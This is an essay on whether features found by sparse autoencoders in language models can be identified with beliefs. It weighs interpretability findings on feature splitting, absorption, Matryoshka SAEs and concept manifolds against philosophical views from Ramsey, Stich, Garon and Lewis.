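Splitting, composition and absorption are all compatible with the view that a network has one true set of features. On this view, the network computes with features that existed before anyone trained a dictionary on it, and an SAE is an imperfect instrument for detecting them. Similarly, a weak telescope shows a double star as a single point of light and a stronger one shows two, but the number of stars doesn't depend on the telescope. If the candidate for the belief about Rex is "dog" in one dictionary and "labrador" in another, the difference is measurement error, and better instruments should reduce it.

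### The case for a true set

Much SAE research starts from this view. Chanin and colleagues write that SAEs should be able to recover a language model's true features if only a few are active at a time and each lies along a direction. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) describes this recovery as an SAE's job, but notes that researchers can check it directly only on artificial data. They choose the feature directions and how often each feature fires, generate activation vectors from them, and check whether the SAE learns those directions.

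The evidence from real networks is indirect. Bricken and colleagues studied a latent for Arabic script. The script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent fires. Ablating the latent made the network worse at predicting Arabic-script tokens. The SAE's training used no information about the network's output, so if the latent corresponded to nothing in the network, it would be a strange coincidence that it both fires on Arabic script and helps predict it.

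The researchers also compared dictionaries from two one-layer language models with different random starting weights. The median latent in one had a correlation of 0.72 with its closest counterpart in the other, compared with 0.46 for neurons. Both networks had learned from the same text, so the agreement might reflect the text rather than how the networks compute. The ablation results make that less likely, at least for the latents the researchers examined closely.

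Bricken and colleagues worried that methods more powerful than SAEs might extract properties from the activations that the network itself cannot access. They preferred SAEs partly because an SAE is built much like the network's own layers and should have similar power to detect a feature. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, distinguish linear representation, in which the network adds a direction to the activation vector for each active feature, from linear accessibility, in which a linear operation, such as a dot product, can read the feature back out. They prove that accessibility requires more neurons, but that the number of features a layer can hold still grows exponentially with its size. A layer may therefore have room for "dog" and for every breed, so capacity alone doesn't determine how finely its features divide a concept.

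A true set of features would narrow the search for a belief. If the network's later layers respond only to features in a certain set, whatever plays the belief role must be one of those features or be made up of them. A latent that matches no feature in the set could at best correlate with whatever plays that role. The search would resemble Lewis's detective story with a fixed list of suspects, but researchers would still need to find out whether the list contained "dog", "labrador" or both.

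### Which grain is the true one

Bricken and colleagues conjectured that the true features are very fine-grained. They imagined the set of features that an SAE would return if its dictionary could be unlimited in size. Many of these features would lie close together in clusters, and a smaller dictionary would cover each cluster with a few broader latents. A small dictionary would then summarise the true features coarsely, and choosing exactly the right size would matter less.

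The conjecture explains some latents that otherwise look odd. Small dictionaries have many latents that fire on every instance of a single token, such as a P at the start of a word. The network has no obvious use for such a feature in the layer that Bricken and colleagues studied, because it can learn which tokens usually follow P without that layer. In larger dictionaries, they found many latents that fire on P in different contexts and have different effects on the output. If these are closer to the true features, the small dictionary combines them into a single P latent because it has too few latents to separate them.

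Bricken and colleagues also explained why a network might need features as fine as "the" in a physics text. In their one-layer network, the effects of features on the output approximately add up. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" raises the score of "Lagrangian" by 2 and a physics context raises it by 3, for a total of 5 when both are present. If the best score in that case is 7, adjusting either effect to reach it would worsen the network's predictions elsewhere. A separate feature for "the" in physics can add the missing 2. This argument is weaker for deeper networks, because their later layers can detect when two features are active together. Bricken and colleagues also acknowledged that their sparsity penalty might be pushing the dictionary towards narrow latents.

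The conjecture also needs a limit on how far splitting can go. In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong* (2024), Lewis Smith of Google DeepMind repeats a point made by Leo Gao of OpenAI, that a wide enough dictionary could have one latent for each data point. Such latents would describe the data but not how the network computes. A defender of fine features could require that the latents produced by each split differ in their effects, as those from the base64 latent did.

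Demian Till drew the opposite conclusion from the same findings in *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024), arguing that fine latents are often mixtures of two true features. Till defines a true feature as a direction that represents one reasonably clear quantity, plays a causal role in the network and is as simple as possible. The simplicity requirement excludes such mixtures, even if they have a clear meaning and clear effects.

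His main example is a network with three features and an SAE with three latents. Features 1 and 2 often occur together, and feature 3 is rare. Suppose the features are at right angles and have strength 1 when active. If features 1 and 2 have a latent each, an input with both adds 2 to the L1 sum, while a single latent for the combination adds only 1.41. But a latent for the combination leaves none for feature 3, which then causes a reconstruction error of 1 whenever it occurs. With λ = 0.1, the SAE has a lower loss with the combination if features 1 and 2 occur together more than about 15 times as often as feature 3 occurs. The dictionary then includes a combination that is not one of the network's features and omits feature 3. A fourth latent might solve this, but if features 1 and 2 occur in varying proportions, the SAE may use it for another mixture of them.

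Till explains splitting in the same way. A latent for "the" in mathematics combines "the" with a mathematical context. A larger dictionary also has room for rarer combinations, such as "the", mathematics and topology. His account and the fine-feature conjecture both predict that latents become narrower as the dictionary grows, and that the narrower latents point in similar directions.

Till proposed distinguishing the two by adding a training penalty on latents whose directions overlap. The penalty should do little harm to reconstruction if the true features are nearly at right angles to one another, and much more if they lie in tight clusters. A reader of the post tried a version of this on a one-layer model with 8,192 latents, and the reconstruction score fell only from 0.846 to 0.828, with about the same number of active latents. This mildly favours Till's view, but it was a single quick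 trial with an unusual form of the penalty, and it didn't test whether the new latents had cleaner effects. Leask and colleagues' meta-SAE also offers partial support, since simpler parts accounted for just over half of the variance in the latents' directions.

A network may also use features at several levels of detail at once. One later computation may depend only on whether Rex is a dog, while another depends on his breed. Chanin and colleagues' spelling results are some evidence against purely fine features, because the model used the same direction for S in "short" as in other words, even though a narrower latent fired on "short" in place of the general one. But the direction for S could equally be one of Till's simple parts. The two views differ over "dog" if the network builds it out of "animal", "pet" and so on. Till's definition would then exclude "dog", while the view that allows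 several levels of detail would still count it as a feature if later layers use it as a unit.

| Privileged grain | Features involved | Occupant of the belief that Rex is a dog |
|---|---|---|
| Finest | one for each breed, or finer still | a group of features, any one of which is enough |
| Simplest parts | "animal", "pet" and others, perhaps not "dog" | possibly several features that must be active together |
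| Several grains | "dog" and "labrador" | "dog", while "labrador" occupies the role of a separate belief |

### Choosing a grain by the length of a message

Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, suggest choosing between dictionaries by *description length*, the total number of bits needed to send a network's activation vectors to someone else within a given error tolerance. The sender transmits the SAE's decoder once and then, for each vector, the active latents and their strengths. For a large data set, the decoder accounts for a small share of the bits. The best SAE is the one with the shortest description length among those that stay within the tolerance.

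If k latents are active, each strength takes B bits and the dictionary has m latents, then one vector takes at most about

k(B + log₂ m) bits.

A larger dictionary usually allows fewer active latents per token (a smaller k), but each active latent takes more bits to specify. For a GPT-2 dictionary with 25,000 latents, 65 active latents per token and 7 bits per strength, the formula gives 1,405 bits per token. Sending the activation vector's 768 numbers directly takes 5,376 bits. The opposite extreme is a dictionary with one latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues give 13,993 bits for this dictionary, but they appear to have multiplied by 7 where their formula adds it, and the correct figure is about 2,006. The ordinary dictionary still gives the shortest description of the three, but it is also the only one that loses information.

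The same idea applies to splitting, as a toy example shows. Let A and B be features that are either present or absent. An SAE can have two latents, one for A and one for B, which both fire when both features are present. Or it can have three latents, for A alone, B alone and both together, of which at most one fires at a time. Both versions reconstruct the vector equally well. Suppose A is present on a fraction a of tokens, B on a fraction b, and both on a fraction c. The average number of active latents is a + b with two latents and a + b − c with three, so a sparsity penalty that counts active latents favours the split whenever c is above zero.

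The description length may not. A latent that fires on a fraction p of tokens takes on average

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits per token. The version with two latents therefore takes H(a) + H(b) bits, and the version with three takes H(a − c) + H(b − c) + H(c). If A and B are each present on 10% of tokens, the results are:

| A and B coincide on | Average active latents: two-latent / three-latent version | Bits per token: two-latent / three-latent version |
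|---|---|---|
| 1% of tokens, as chance predicts | 0.20 / 0.19 | 0.938 / 0.954 |
| 8% of tokens | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.938 / 0.685 |

The split makes the message longer when A and B are unrelated, so the rule rejects it, but the rule accepts it when they usually occur together. With these numbers, the result changes when A and B occur together on about 2.5% of tokens.

This gives a definite answer, but the answer depends partly on how the sender has to write the message. The two versions contain the same information, because anyone who knows which latents fire in one can work out which fire in the other. A code based on how the latents depend on one another would use the same number of bits for either version, about 0.68 per token when A and B coincide on 8% of tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues code each latent separately so that people can understand each one on its own. That is a reasonable requirement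 for an explanation, but it concerns the reader rather than the network.

The tolerance also affects the grain. In the Rex example, "dog" alone leaves an error of 0.25. The sender must send something about the breed unless that error is acceptable. Ayonrinde and colleagues also let the sender set the tolerance by how much the error changes the network's predictions. This ties the grain more closely to what the network uses, although someone still has to decide how large a change is acceptable. They say they cannot guarantee that an SAE's features are the "true" ones.

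Their experiment used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, rather than a language model. Among SAEs with the same reconstruction error, narrow ones learned small fragments of digits and very wide ones learned something close to whole digits. The SAE with the shortest description learned pen strokes, which seem a natural unit for handwriting. But when Bricken and colleagues tried a related measure on their language model, it generally didn't track how interpretable the latents seemed, and it sometimes gave better scores to SAEs with hundreds of active latents.

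Minimising description length can also favour features at several levels of detail at once. All birds are animals, so an ordinary SAE may have one latent for birds and another for all other animals. Ayonrinde and colleagues compare this with a nested message that first encodes whether an animal is present and, if so, whether it is a bird. The nested message is always shorter, though sometimes only slightly. If 10% of tokens concern animals and half of those concern birds, it takes 0.569 bits per token instead of 0.573. A sparsity penalty that counts active latents never favours the nested version, because every bird activates two latents instead of one.

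### Keeping broad latents beside narrow ones

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, train an SAE to keep broad latents as it learns narrow ones. They named the design after Russian nesting dolls. The latents have a fixed order, and the first m₁ must reconstruct the activation vector as well as possible on their own. The first m₂ must then do the same, and so on up to the full dictionary. If x̂(m) is the reconstruction from the first m latents, the loss is

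L(x) = ‖x − x̂(m₁)‖² + ‖x − x̂(m₂)‖² + … + ‖x − x̂(mₙ)‖² + αL_aux

The last term, weighted by α, is the usual term for reviving dead latents. In their main experiments, Bussmann and colleagues enforce sparsity by keeping only the strongest activations in each batch of tokens, so they don't need an L1 penalty in the loss.

The Rex example shows why this discourages absorption. Suppose the smallest nested dictionary has one latent and the full dictionary has two. If the first latent is "dog" and the second represents what is specific to labradors, the error on Rex's vector is 0.25 for the smallest dictionary and 0 for the full one, for a total of 0.25. If the first is a "dog" latent that doesn't fire on labradors and the second is a separate "labrador" latent, the smallest dictionary reconstructs none of Rex's vector, and the total error rises to 1.25. An ordinary SAE has no error in either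 case and can use one fewer active latent by letting "labrador" absorb "dog".

Bussmann and colleagues tested the Matryoshka SAE on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, with 65,536 latents and an average of 40 active per token. Its absorption rate on the first-letter task was 0.05, compared with 0.49 for a standard SAE. It needed one latent per letter on average, while the standard SAE needed three. It explained slightly less of the variance in the activations, 70% against 72%. In another test, the researchers ablated the latents for one concept and measured the effect on classifiers they had trained for that concept and others. The ablation damaged the target classifier and spared the others more cleanly than it did with six other SAE designs, but the test did not measure the network's own behaviour.

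The results show that absorption is partly a product of the training method, but they don't show that the network has features at several levels of detail. Bussmann and colleagues tested the method on artificial data in which some features occur only when a broader one does. The standard SAE's broad latents stopped firing when the narrower ones fired, while the Matryoshka SAE recovered the hierarchy. But the researchers had built that hierarchy into the data. For Gemma, they set the nested sizes at 2,048, 6,144, 14,336, 30,720 and 65,536, and other sizes might produce other broad latents. They also tried drawing the sizes at random during training, but chose fixed ones because these scored slightly better.

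Some evidence suggests that the method does more than impose a hierarchy. When Bussmann and colleagues fed the Matryoshka SAE's reconstructions back into Gemma, its predictions were about as good as with the standard SAE's reconstructions, at least when many latents were active. The network may therefore make little use of the information that the Matryoshka SAE lost. The evidence would be stronger if the later layers responded to "dog" in the same way whatever the breed, and if this held for dictionaries with different nested sizes.

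### Smith's objection

Smith doubts that any list of features can describe everything a network computes. He accepts that networks represent some or many of the features they use as directions, but he questions two claims that together make up the *strong feature hypothesis*. The first is that networks represent all or nearly all of their features this way. The second is *monosemanticity*, the assumption that each direction has a single meaning that people can understand in isolation. Finding many features doesn't establish the hypothesis, because a network can have many features that are directions and also do things that no such feature explains.

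Part of Smith's case is that the world may not divide naturally into simple concepts for a network to represent. "Dog" might be a simple concept or a compound of breeds, and "greyhound" might be just as simple as "dog". That possibility is a problem for anyone who expects the true features to match ordinary words. A realist can reply that the true features are whatever directions the network uses, whether or not people have words for them. Smith grants that this is possible, but it would make the features less useful for finding beliefs, which common sense describes in ordinary words.

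Smith also argues that a feature's meaning depends on how the network uses it. A computer program that repeats a step ten times may keep a counter, which has a clear job but corresponds to nothing in the program's input or output. If a network had a feature like this, looking at the texts on which it fires would not reveal its job. Smith found a milder case in small language models. Some latents seemed to track whether a noun was singular or plural in sentences with relative clauses, but the texts that activated them most suggested something more specific. Functionalists already accept that use matters, and a realist can accept it too by identifying features through their effects as well as their causes.

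The objection that some knowledge may have no feature at all is harder to answer. Smith borrows the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea of *tacit* representation, in which a system behaves as if it knew something without storing it as a separate item. A chess player may have an explicit picture of the board, but can't need an explicit rule for every step, because applying each rule would then require another rule, without end. Smith's example is AlphaZero, a chess program that searches through possible continuations before it moves. If it chooses move A over move B after a long search, some internal state presumably records the choice, but perhaps none records the reasons for it.

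Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) raise a related doubt in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. Most computer programs use data structures more complex than a collection of items, and neural networks may too. A list of active features such as "Rex", "Fido" and "biting" doesn't show which dog bit the other. A realist can add features for who did what, or allow a feature to take up several dimensions instead of one. But the more kinds of thing count as features, the harder it is to test the claim that the network computes only with features.

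Smith thinks the search for features can find examples of what a network represents, but he doubts that a catalogue of features could guarantee that nothing important is missing. A realist about belief may not need that guarantee. A feature could occupy the role of the belief that Rex is a dog even if much else in the network does not work through features. The text states Rex's breed, and many later computations could use the information that he is a dog, so an explicit representation of it would be useful. The belief that a knight in chess moves in an L-shape may be different, because a network could follow the rule in every game without having a feature that represents it.

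## The views that no single feature is the belief

A network that follows the rule for moving a knight without a feature for that rule may have no belief about knights. In *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990) argue that if human memory works similarly, people have no beliefs either. Other philosophers, including Lewis, think that someone can have beliefs without a separate state for each. Both positions question the assumption that a belief, such as the belief that Rex is a dog, has to be one item on a list of features.

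### Beliefs as separate causes

Ramsey and colleagues start from how people ordinarily talk about beliefs. It makes sense to say that Henry woke from a nap and had forgotten only that the car keys are in the refrigerator, so common sense must treat a belief as something a person can lose on its own.

Their next example is about action. Alice wants to send e-mail and to talk to her research assistant. She believes she can do both at her office, and she goes there. On the common-sense view, she may have gone only because she wanted to see her assistant, even if she would otherwise have gone for the e-mail. The same holds for reasoning. A butler claims that he spent the night at the village hotel and came back on the morning train. Inspector Clouseau believes that the hotel is closed for the season and that the train is out of service, and he concludes that the butler is lying. He may have used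 his belief about the hotel, his belief about the train, or both, and on the common-sense view there is usually a fact about which he used.

Ramsey and colleagues use the term *propositional modularity* for the assumptions that beliefs are separate states with content and that each can help cause one thought or action while having no part in another.

They then trained two small neural networks that seem to have no such states. Network A had 16 input units, four hidden units and one output unit. Each input was a sentence encoded as 16 ones and zeros, eight for the animal and eight for the attribute, so "Dogs have fur" was 11000011 00001111. They trained the network until its output was above 0.9 for ten true sentences and below 0.1 for six false ones, such as "Fish have fleas". It also correctly classified "Cats have legs" and "Cats have scales", which were not in its training set.

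In a semantic network, an older kind of memory model, each proposition has its own node, so a researcher can delete one node without changing the others. Network A has no separate part for each proposition, because each weight helps to store many propositions and each answer depends on many weights. Ramsey and colleagues conclude that it makes no sense to ask whether the stored information that dogs have paws played any part when the network judged that dogs have fur.

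Network B learned the same 16 sentences as Network A and one more, "Fish have eggs". Its weights differed from Network A's in many places, and no identifiable part of the difference corresponded to the extra sentence. Any number of other networks could store the information that dogs have fur, and Ramsey and colleagues argue that these networks have nothing in common that a theory of networks could describe. Common sense treats people who believe that dogs have fur as a natural group for psychology, but in the theory of networks they would be a miscellaneous collection.

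Ramsey and colleagues argue that if human memory resembles Network A, people have no beliefs, but they don't claim that it does. Their argument also assumes that if the everyday theory of belief is wrong in this way, beliefs don't exist. A better theory often keeps the things that an older theory described wrongly. Copernicus corrected Ptolemy about the planets without showing that there were none, whereas the chemists who gave up phlogiston concluded that it did not exist. Ramsey and colleagues admit that deciding which case belief resembles is a judgment call. The philosopher Frances Egan resists the assumption in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*. She points out that quantum physics does not vindicate the everyday view of middle-sized objects, and that this doesn't mean there are no tables or chairs.

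### Whether a shared store can have separate parts

Ramsey and colleagues concede that finding separate encodings hidden in the weights would seriously undermine their argument. They think critics have to show that such encodings are likely, and several critics have tried.

The philosopher Andy Clark argued that Ramsey and colleagues had looked at too low a level. Individual weights and units may have no clear meaning, but grouping a network's activation patterns by similarity can reveal categories that do. Stich called Clark's proposal clever but disagreed with it. The cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky challenged the claim that networks with the same belief have nothing in common. The simplest network, with one layer of weights w, accepts the sentence with input p if the dot product of w and p is above some threshold. All the networks that accept the sentence therefore share a describable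 property, which is that their weights lie on the same side of a plane in the space of possible weights. Ramsey and colleagues could answer that this property only restates that these networks accept p.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the Fate of Folk Psychology*, attack the assumption that if two representations share the same units and connections, one can't be active without the other. They offer a concrete network as a counterexample. An even simpler, invented network shows how sharing and separateness can go together. It has two inputs and two outputs, and each output is a weighted sum of the inputs. It has to store two facts for Clouseau. A question about the hotel is the input (1, 1) and should produce the output (2, 1), which stands for "closed". A question about the train is the input (1, −1) and should produce (1, 2), which stands for "out of service". These weights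 do both jobs:

| Connection | Share for the hotel | Share for the train | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input 1 to output 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Input 2 to output 1 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Input 1 to output 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| Input 2 to output 2 | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

Every weight helps to store both facts. But when the question is about the hotel, the train's shares of the weights add 0.5 − 0.5 to one output and 1 − 1 to the other, so they cancel. A researcher could therefore make the network "forget" the train by subtracting its shares from all four weights, without changing the answer about the hotel, just as we would ordinarily expect Henry to be able to forget the train and still remember the hotel.

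Eliminativists replied to Forster and Saidel that whatever is causally separate in their model is not truly distributed. They could say the same here, because each fact would have its own weights if the researcher described the inputs by how far they point along (1, 1) and (1, −1). But if "distributed" means that no change of description could separate the parts, then a network can spread its information over all its units without being distributed, and Ramsey and colleagues' argument applies to fewer networks than it seemed to. The argument would often not apply to superposition in a language model, because features whose directions are nearly at right angles can also be nearly separate.

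Network A is a harder case than the invented one. It stores 16 sentences using four hidden units, its units don't simply add up their inputs, and the inputs for "Dogs have fur" and "Dogs have paws" overlap heavily. It may or may not have separable parts of this kind.

### What sparse autoencoders add to the dispute

SAEs decompose activation vectors, but Ramsey and colleagues deny that activations could be beliefs. People can believe for years that kangaroos are marsupials without thinking about it, but a pattern of activation in Network A disappears as soon as the input changes, and the network can have only one pattern at a time. Some critics suggested that the belief is a lasting disposition to produce the pattern. Ramsey and colleagues answer that these dispositions all depend on the same weights, so it is unclear what it would mean for one of them to be active in an inference while another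 is not.

These objections are weaker for the belief about Rex. The model gets this belief from the text, so the belief needs to last only as long as the text does, and later tokens can draw on the activations of earlier ones. One activation vector can also be the sum of many features, so a single pattern can carry several beliefs at once. The objections still apply to whatever the model knows about kangaroos when the text doesn't mention them. That knowledge is in the weights, which an ordinary SAE does not analyse.

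Each latent in an SAE is a separate item, often with a meaning that people can state, and researchers can test its effects one at a time. For a belief that comes from the text, an SAE therefore seems to supply what Ramsey and colleagues could not find. But an SAE's design forces it to describe every activation vector as a sum of separate latents, whether or not the network processes them separately.

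Henry's case suggests testing a belief by removing one item and seeing whether everything else survives. For Rex, ablating "dog" removes only u, the direction common to all dogs, while ablating "labrador" also removes the breed's part along v. The dictionary determines which latents researchers can ablate, but it doesn't change how removing u alone or v alone would affect the network. Which beliefs the model can lose on their own therefore need not depend on the dictionary. If some later computations depend only on u and others only on v, the network has two separate causes, and the "labrador" latent combines them. If every later computation needs both, the "dog" latent picks out only half of one cause.

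In Chanin and colleagues' spelling experiment, latents did not match causes one to one, because the SAE had split one separable direction, for "starts with S", between two latents. The better conclusion is that SAEs can help researchers find separate causes but cannot by themselves show that such causes exist.

Alice's case is more demanding. Suppose that a language model concludes that the butler is lying, and that it has one latent for the closed hotel and another for the cancelled train. Ablating either latent alone leaves the conclusion unchanged. Both latents may have contributed, or only the hotel latent may have, with the train latent taking over once the hotel latent was gone, as Alice's wish to send e-mail would have done. Labels and single ablations can't distinguish these possibilities, so researchers have to trace the steps between the latents and the conclusion in the unedited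 run.

### Beliefs as a map

Lewis questioned the demand for separate states itself. In *Reduction of Mind* (1994), he compares two pieces of paper that both carry the information that the Melbourne suburb of Collingwood is east of Fitzroy. One is covered with sentences, and it may be possible to tear off a scrap containing only the sentence that says this. The other is a map, and any scrap that shows Collingwood to the east of Fitzroy also shows other things, such as that they are adjacent and that a street runs along the border. A hologram is even less like a page of writing, because each piece of a broken hologram keeps a blurred version of the whole picture. Lewis mentions connectionist networks as a famous example of the same kind.

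If beliefs are like a map, Lewis writes, "'beliefs' is a bogus plural". People then have beliefs in the way they have the blues or the mumps, and there is no such thing as one of them. He doesn't assert that beliefs are like this, and he thinks neither common sense nor grammar settles the question. Whether there is such a thing as one shiver is also open. If some neuron fired every two seconds and each firing caused four seconds of shivering, it would be reasonable to call each four-second episode a shiver, even though the shivers would overlap. If the facts about the body were different in some other way, "shivers" would be a bogus plural.

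The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, who share much of Lewis's functionalism, have also defended map-like belief. They hold that one structured state can carry many contents, as a map does, without a separate part for each.

In Lewis's summary of his position, content belongs to the whole system of beliefs and desires, which may or may not divide into smaller pieces with content of their own. The system is an inner state that typically causes behaviour and changes with perception. Its content is whatever beliefs and desires best make sense of the behaviour it typically causes. The toy theory can stay as it is, but when "Rex is a dog" is filled in for p, the belief role no longer has to pick out a separate state with its own causes, just as a temperature of 20 degrees is not a part of the object that has it.

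Lewis allows a defender of single beliefs to say that the belief about Collingwood is the state of having some map or other that puts it east of Fitzroy, but only if the defender gives up the idea that one belief can occupy a causal role. Countless different maps would qualify, so the state is highly disjunctive, and Lewis denies that such states are causes. Elsewhere in the essay he compares a similar claim to saying that meat fried in Footscray cooked because it was either fried in Footscray or boiled in Bundoora, when in fact it cooked because it was fried.

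By Lewis's standard, the large dictionary's trio of "labrador", "poodle" and "other dogs" is a poor occupant for the belief that Rex is a dog, because only "labrador" was active and had any effect. But Lewis also warns against seeing variety where there is a common description. He imagines two identical mechanical calculators that carry numbers in register A or register B, depending on a switch. The role of carrying seventeen has the same occupant in both machines: a state of the register that the switch selects, or equivalently of a part large enough to include the switch and both registers. If "poodle" and "other dogs" also contain the direction u, then u is a common description for the dog latents, and the occupant can be described without an "or". If the latents have nothing in common, the natural candidate is a state of a larger part of the network.

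Margolis and Laurence (2002), in *Lewis's Strawman*, object that maps cannot represent many of the things people believe. It is hard to see what on a map could correspond to the belief that sugar would dissolve if someone put it in this coffee, or the belief that Sam believes that Cathy said that Dave hoped she would win. They also argue that people can understand the sentence "San Francisco is north of Los Angeles", which has only that content, so they must be able to have a thought with only that content.

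Their examples are stronger objections to literal maps than to Lewis's main idea. A state with thousands of dimensions might represent conditionals and other people's beliefs without having a separable part for each. The argument from sentences is harder to dismiss, since a language model can produce the sentence "Rex is a dog" and nothing more. But a tourist can read one fact off a map and state it in one sentence. The tourist's thought may have a single content when stated, even if nothing stored that content separately beforehand.

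Henry's forgetfulness is hard for the map view to explain, though it may be able to. Rubbing the keys off a map of the kitchen also removes the information that they are near the milk and that something metal is in the refrigerator, so strictly Henry has forgotten more than one thing. Lewis allows a state to deserve its name without fitting the common-sense description perfectly, and this case may be close enough. Ramsey and colleagues warn that with too much tolerance we could also rescue phlogiston, by identifying it with oxygen and admitting that chemists had been wrong about many of its properties. Lewis himself thinks it is indeterminate whether "dephlogisticated air", an old name from the phlogiston theory, refers to oxygen or to nothing. He is confident that common-sense psychology fares much better.

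For Rex, the simplest map-like occupant is the whole activation vector, u + 0.5v. It is the same whichever dictionary researchers use, and it carries the information that he is a dog and that he is a labrador. But almost any change in the text changes the whole vector. If the sentence also mentions that Rex is asleep, the state is new, although common sense would say that the belief that he is a dog is the same. Recognising it as the same belief requires something that the two vectors share, which might be a direction or a region of activation space.

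### One curve and many latents

Recent work on language models has found structures larger than a latent and smaller than the whole state. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026), a study led by the interpretability company Goodfire, used text templates in which one thing varied, such as a temperature, colour, age or day of the week. In a middle layer of Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, the activation vectors for each concept lay along a smooth curve or surface, with similar values close together. When the researchers moved the activations gradually from the average for one value to the average for another, the model's answers also shifted gradually.

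An SAE can represent a curve like this in two ways. It can use a few latents whose directions span the space containing the curve. All of these latents are active everywhere on the curve, and only their strengths vary. Bhalla and colleagues call this *capture*. For a curve that lies in k dimensions, it requires one fixed group of at most k latents that reconstructs every point on the curve to within a small error. Alternatively, the SAE can *tile* the curve, with different latents responding to different stretches of it.

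An invented example shows why an SAE would come to prefer tiles. Let the vectors for temperature lie on a quarter of a circle of radius 1, from (1, 0) for the coldest to (0, 1) for the hottest. A dictionary with two latents, "cold" along the first axis and "hot" along the second, can reconstruct every temperature perfectly. For the one in the middle, both fire at 0.71. Now add a third latent, "mild", pointing at the middle of the curve. Colder temperatures can use "cold" and "mild", and hotter ones "mild" and "hot". The reconstruction is still perfect, but the strengths now add up to less, which the L1 penalty rewards:

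| Evenly spaced latents | Where they fire | Average sum of strengths |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | both fire everywhere except at the opposite end | 1.27 |
| 3 | "cold" and "hot" fire on half of the curve each, "mild" on nearly all of it | 1.05 |
| 11 | most fire on a fifth of the curve | 1.00 |

Each added latent makes the penalty a little smaller. A researcher who looked only at the labels would see "cold" split into "freezing", "chilly" and so on, even though the curve had not changed.

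Bhalla and colleagues prove that a curve is captured if the reconstruction is good, some k latents span the curve's space exactly, and every two latents in the dictionary have a cosine similarity below 1/(2k − 1), which is 1/3 for a curve in a plane. The proof assumes an idealised procedure for choosing the latents' strengths. In the invented example, the dictionary with two latents meets the similarity condition. In the dictionary with three, "cold" and "mild" have a similarity of 0.71, so the proof does not guarantee capture.

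Bhalla and colleagues first tested the idea on artificial data. They built 48 shapes of eight kinds, including circles, spheres and helices, placed them in a 128-dimensional space and trained SAEs with 512 latents on sums of a few shapes at a time. The SAEs captured the shapes best when about four latents could be active at once. With fewer, the SAEs split each shape across unrelated groups of latents. With many more, many overlapping latents fired for each point and no small group accounted for the shape, a result they call *dilution*.

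They trained five SAE designs on Llama, including Matryoshka, and analysed only those that explained more than 85% of the variance. For each curve, they added the most useful latents one at a time and measured how much of the curve the group could reconstruct. Reconstruction kept improving well after the number of latents exceeded the curve's dimensions, so none of the curves had the compact group of latents that capture requires. On average across the designs, the SAEs were in the diluted state. Plots of individual latents also showed tiles. Different latents responded to different days of the week, and the latents for years responded to overlapping ranges or repeated every ten years.

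A concept that splits in a larger dictionary may therefore be one continuous object that the SAE has divided among several latents. Bhalla and colleagues suggest this also explains why separately trained dictionaries can differ, since there are many ways to tile the same curve. On this account, neither the narrow latents nor the broad one has to be the network's real unit.

How far the account extends to "dog" is unclear. Bhalla and colleagues chose concepts that vary continuously, or nearly so, and used texts in which little else changed, whereas dog breeds have no obvious order. They also developed a method of grouping latents by whether they fire together or apart more than their overall frequencies would predict. It recovered the groups for temperature and colours, and found an unexpected one for degrees of scientific uncertainty, but they call grouping latents after training an unreliable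 workaround. Latents for "labrador" and "poodle" would rarely fire on the same token, whether they covered parts of one surface or represented two separate kinds. Moving the activations from one to the other would be more informative, because it would show whether the model describes something in between, such as a labradoodle, or jumps from one breed to the other.

### A model's estimate as a point on a surface

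Sarfati and colleagues (2026), in *The Shape of Beliefs*, studied a case closer to a belief role. They gave Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model, long lists of whole numbers drawn at random from a bell curve. After enough numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly followed the same curve, so it had in effect estimated the curve's mean and spread from the list. When the researchers changed the curve partway through, the model's estimates moved to the new values, quickly for the mean and more slowly for the spread.

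In a late layer, changing the mean while keeping the spread fixed moved the activation vector along a curve. Changing the spread moved it along another curve, roughly at right angles to the first. The vector's position has some of the causes and effects of a belief about the numbers, because evidence in the text changes it and the model's predictions depend on it. This is "belief" in a thin, statistical sense, since nothing in the task corresponds to desire.

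Steering supports the claim that the model uses the curve. Moving the activations in a straight line from the point for a low mean to the point for a high one cuts across the bend of the curve and makes the model's predictions more spread out along the way. Moving them along the curve raises the estimated mean and leaves the spread nearly unchanged, at least over a certain range. The points on the curve therefore act as intermediate estimates, unlike those on the straight line. This is stronger evidence than a gradual change in outputs, which any gradual change to the activations would tend to produce.

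The result fits neither Ramsey and colleagues' separate beliefs nor Lewis's undivided map exactly. An estimate of the mean is a position on a surface rather than an item that the network could have or lack, and every position also fixes an estimate of the spread, much as any scrap of a map shows more than one fact. When Sarfati and colleagues tried to rebuild the whole surface by adding a curve for the mean to a curve for the spread, the fit was good near their starting point and poor at the corners, so the two estimates are not simply separate parts. But they could change one estimate while barely changing the other, which is much of what people ordinarily assume about Henry's memory.

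### Where a region ends

Unlike a latent, a curve or region does not depend on the size of the dictionary, which makes it a better candidate in that respect. A researcher can measure it without an SAE, as Sarfati and colleagues did. But anyone who identifies a particular belief with a region has to say where the region ends.

Some of the difficulty in saying which feature is the belief is harmless. If the model's answers drift from "warm" to "hot" as the activations move along the temperature curve, there is no exact point where the belief that it is warm ends and the belief that it is hot begins. Ordinary speakers don't draw an exact line between warm and hot either. Lewis similarly points out that it is vague when simmering becomes boiling, but nobody concludes that boiling is not a physical process.

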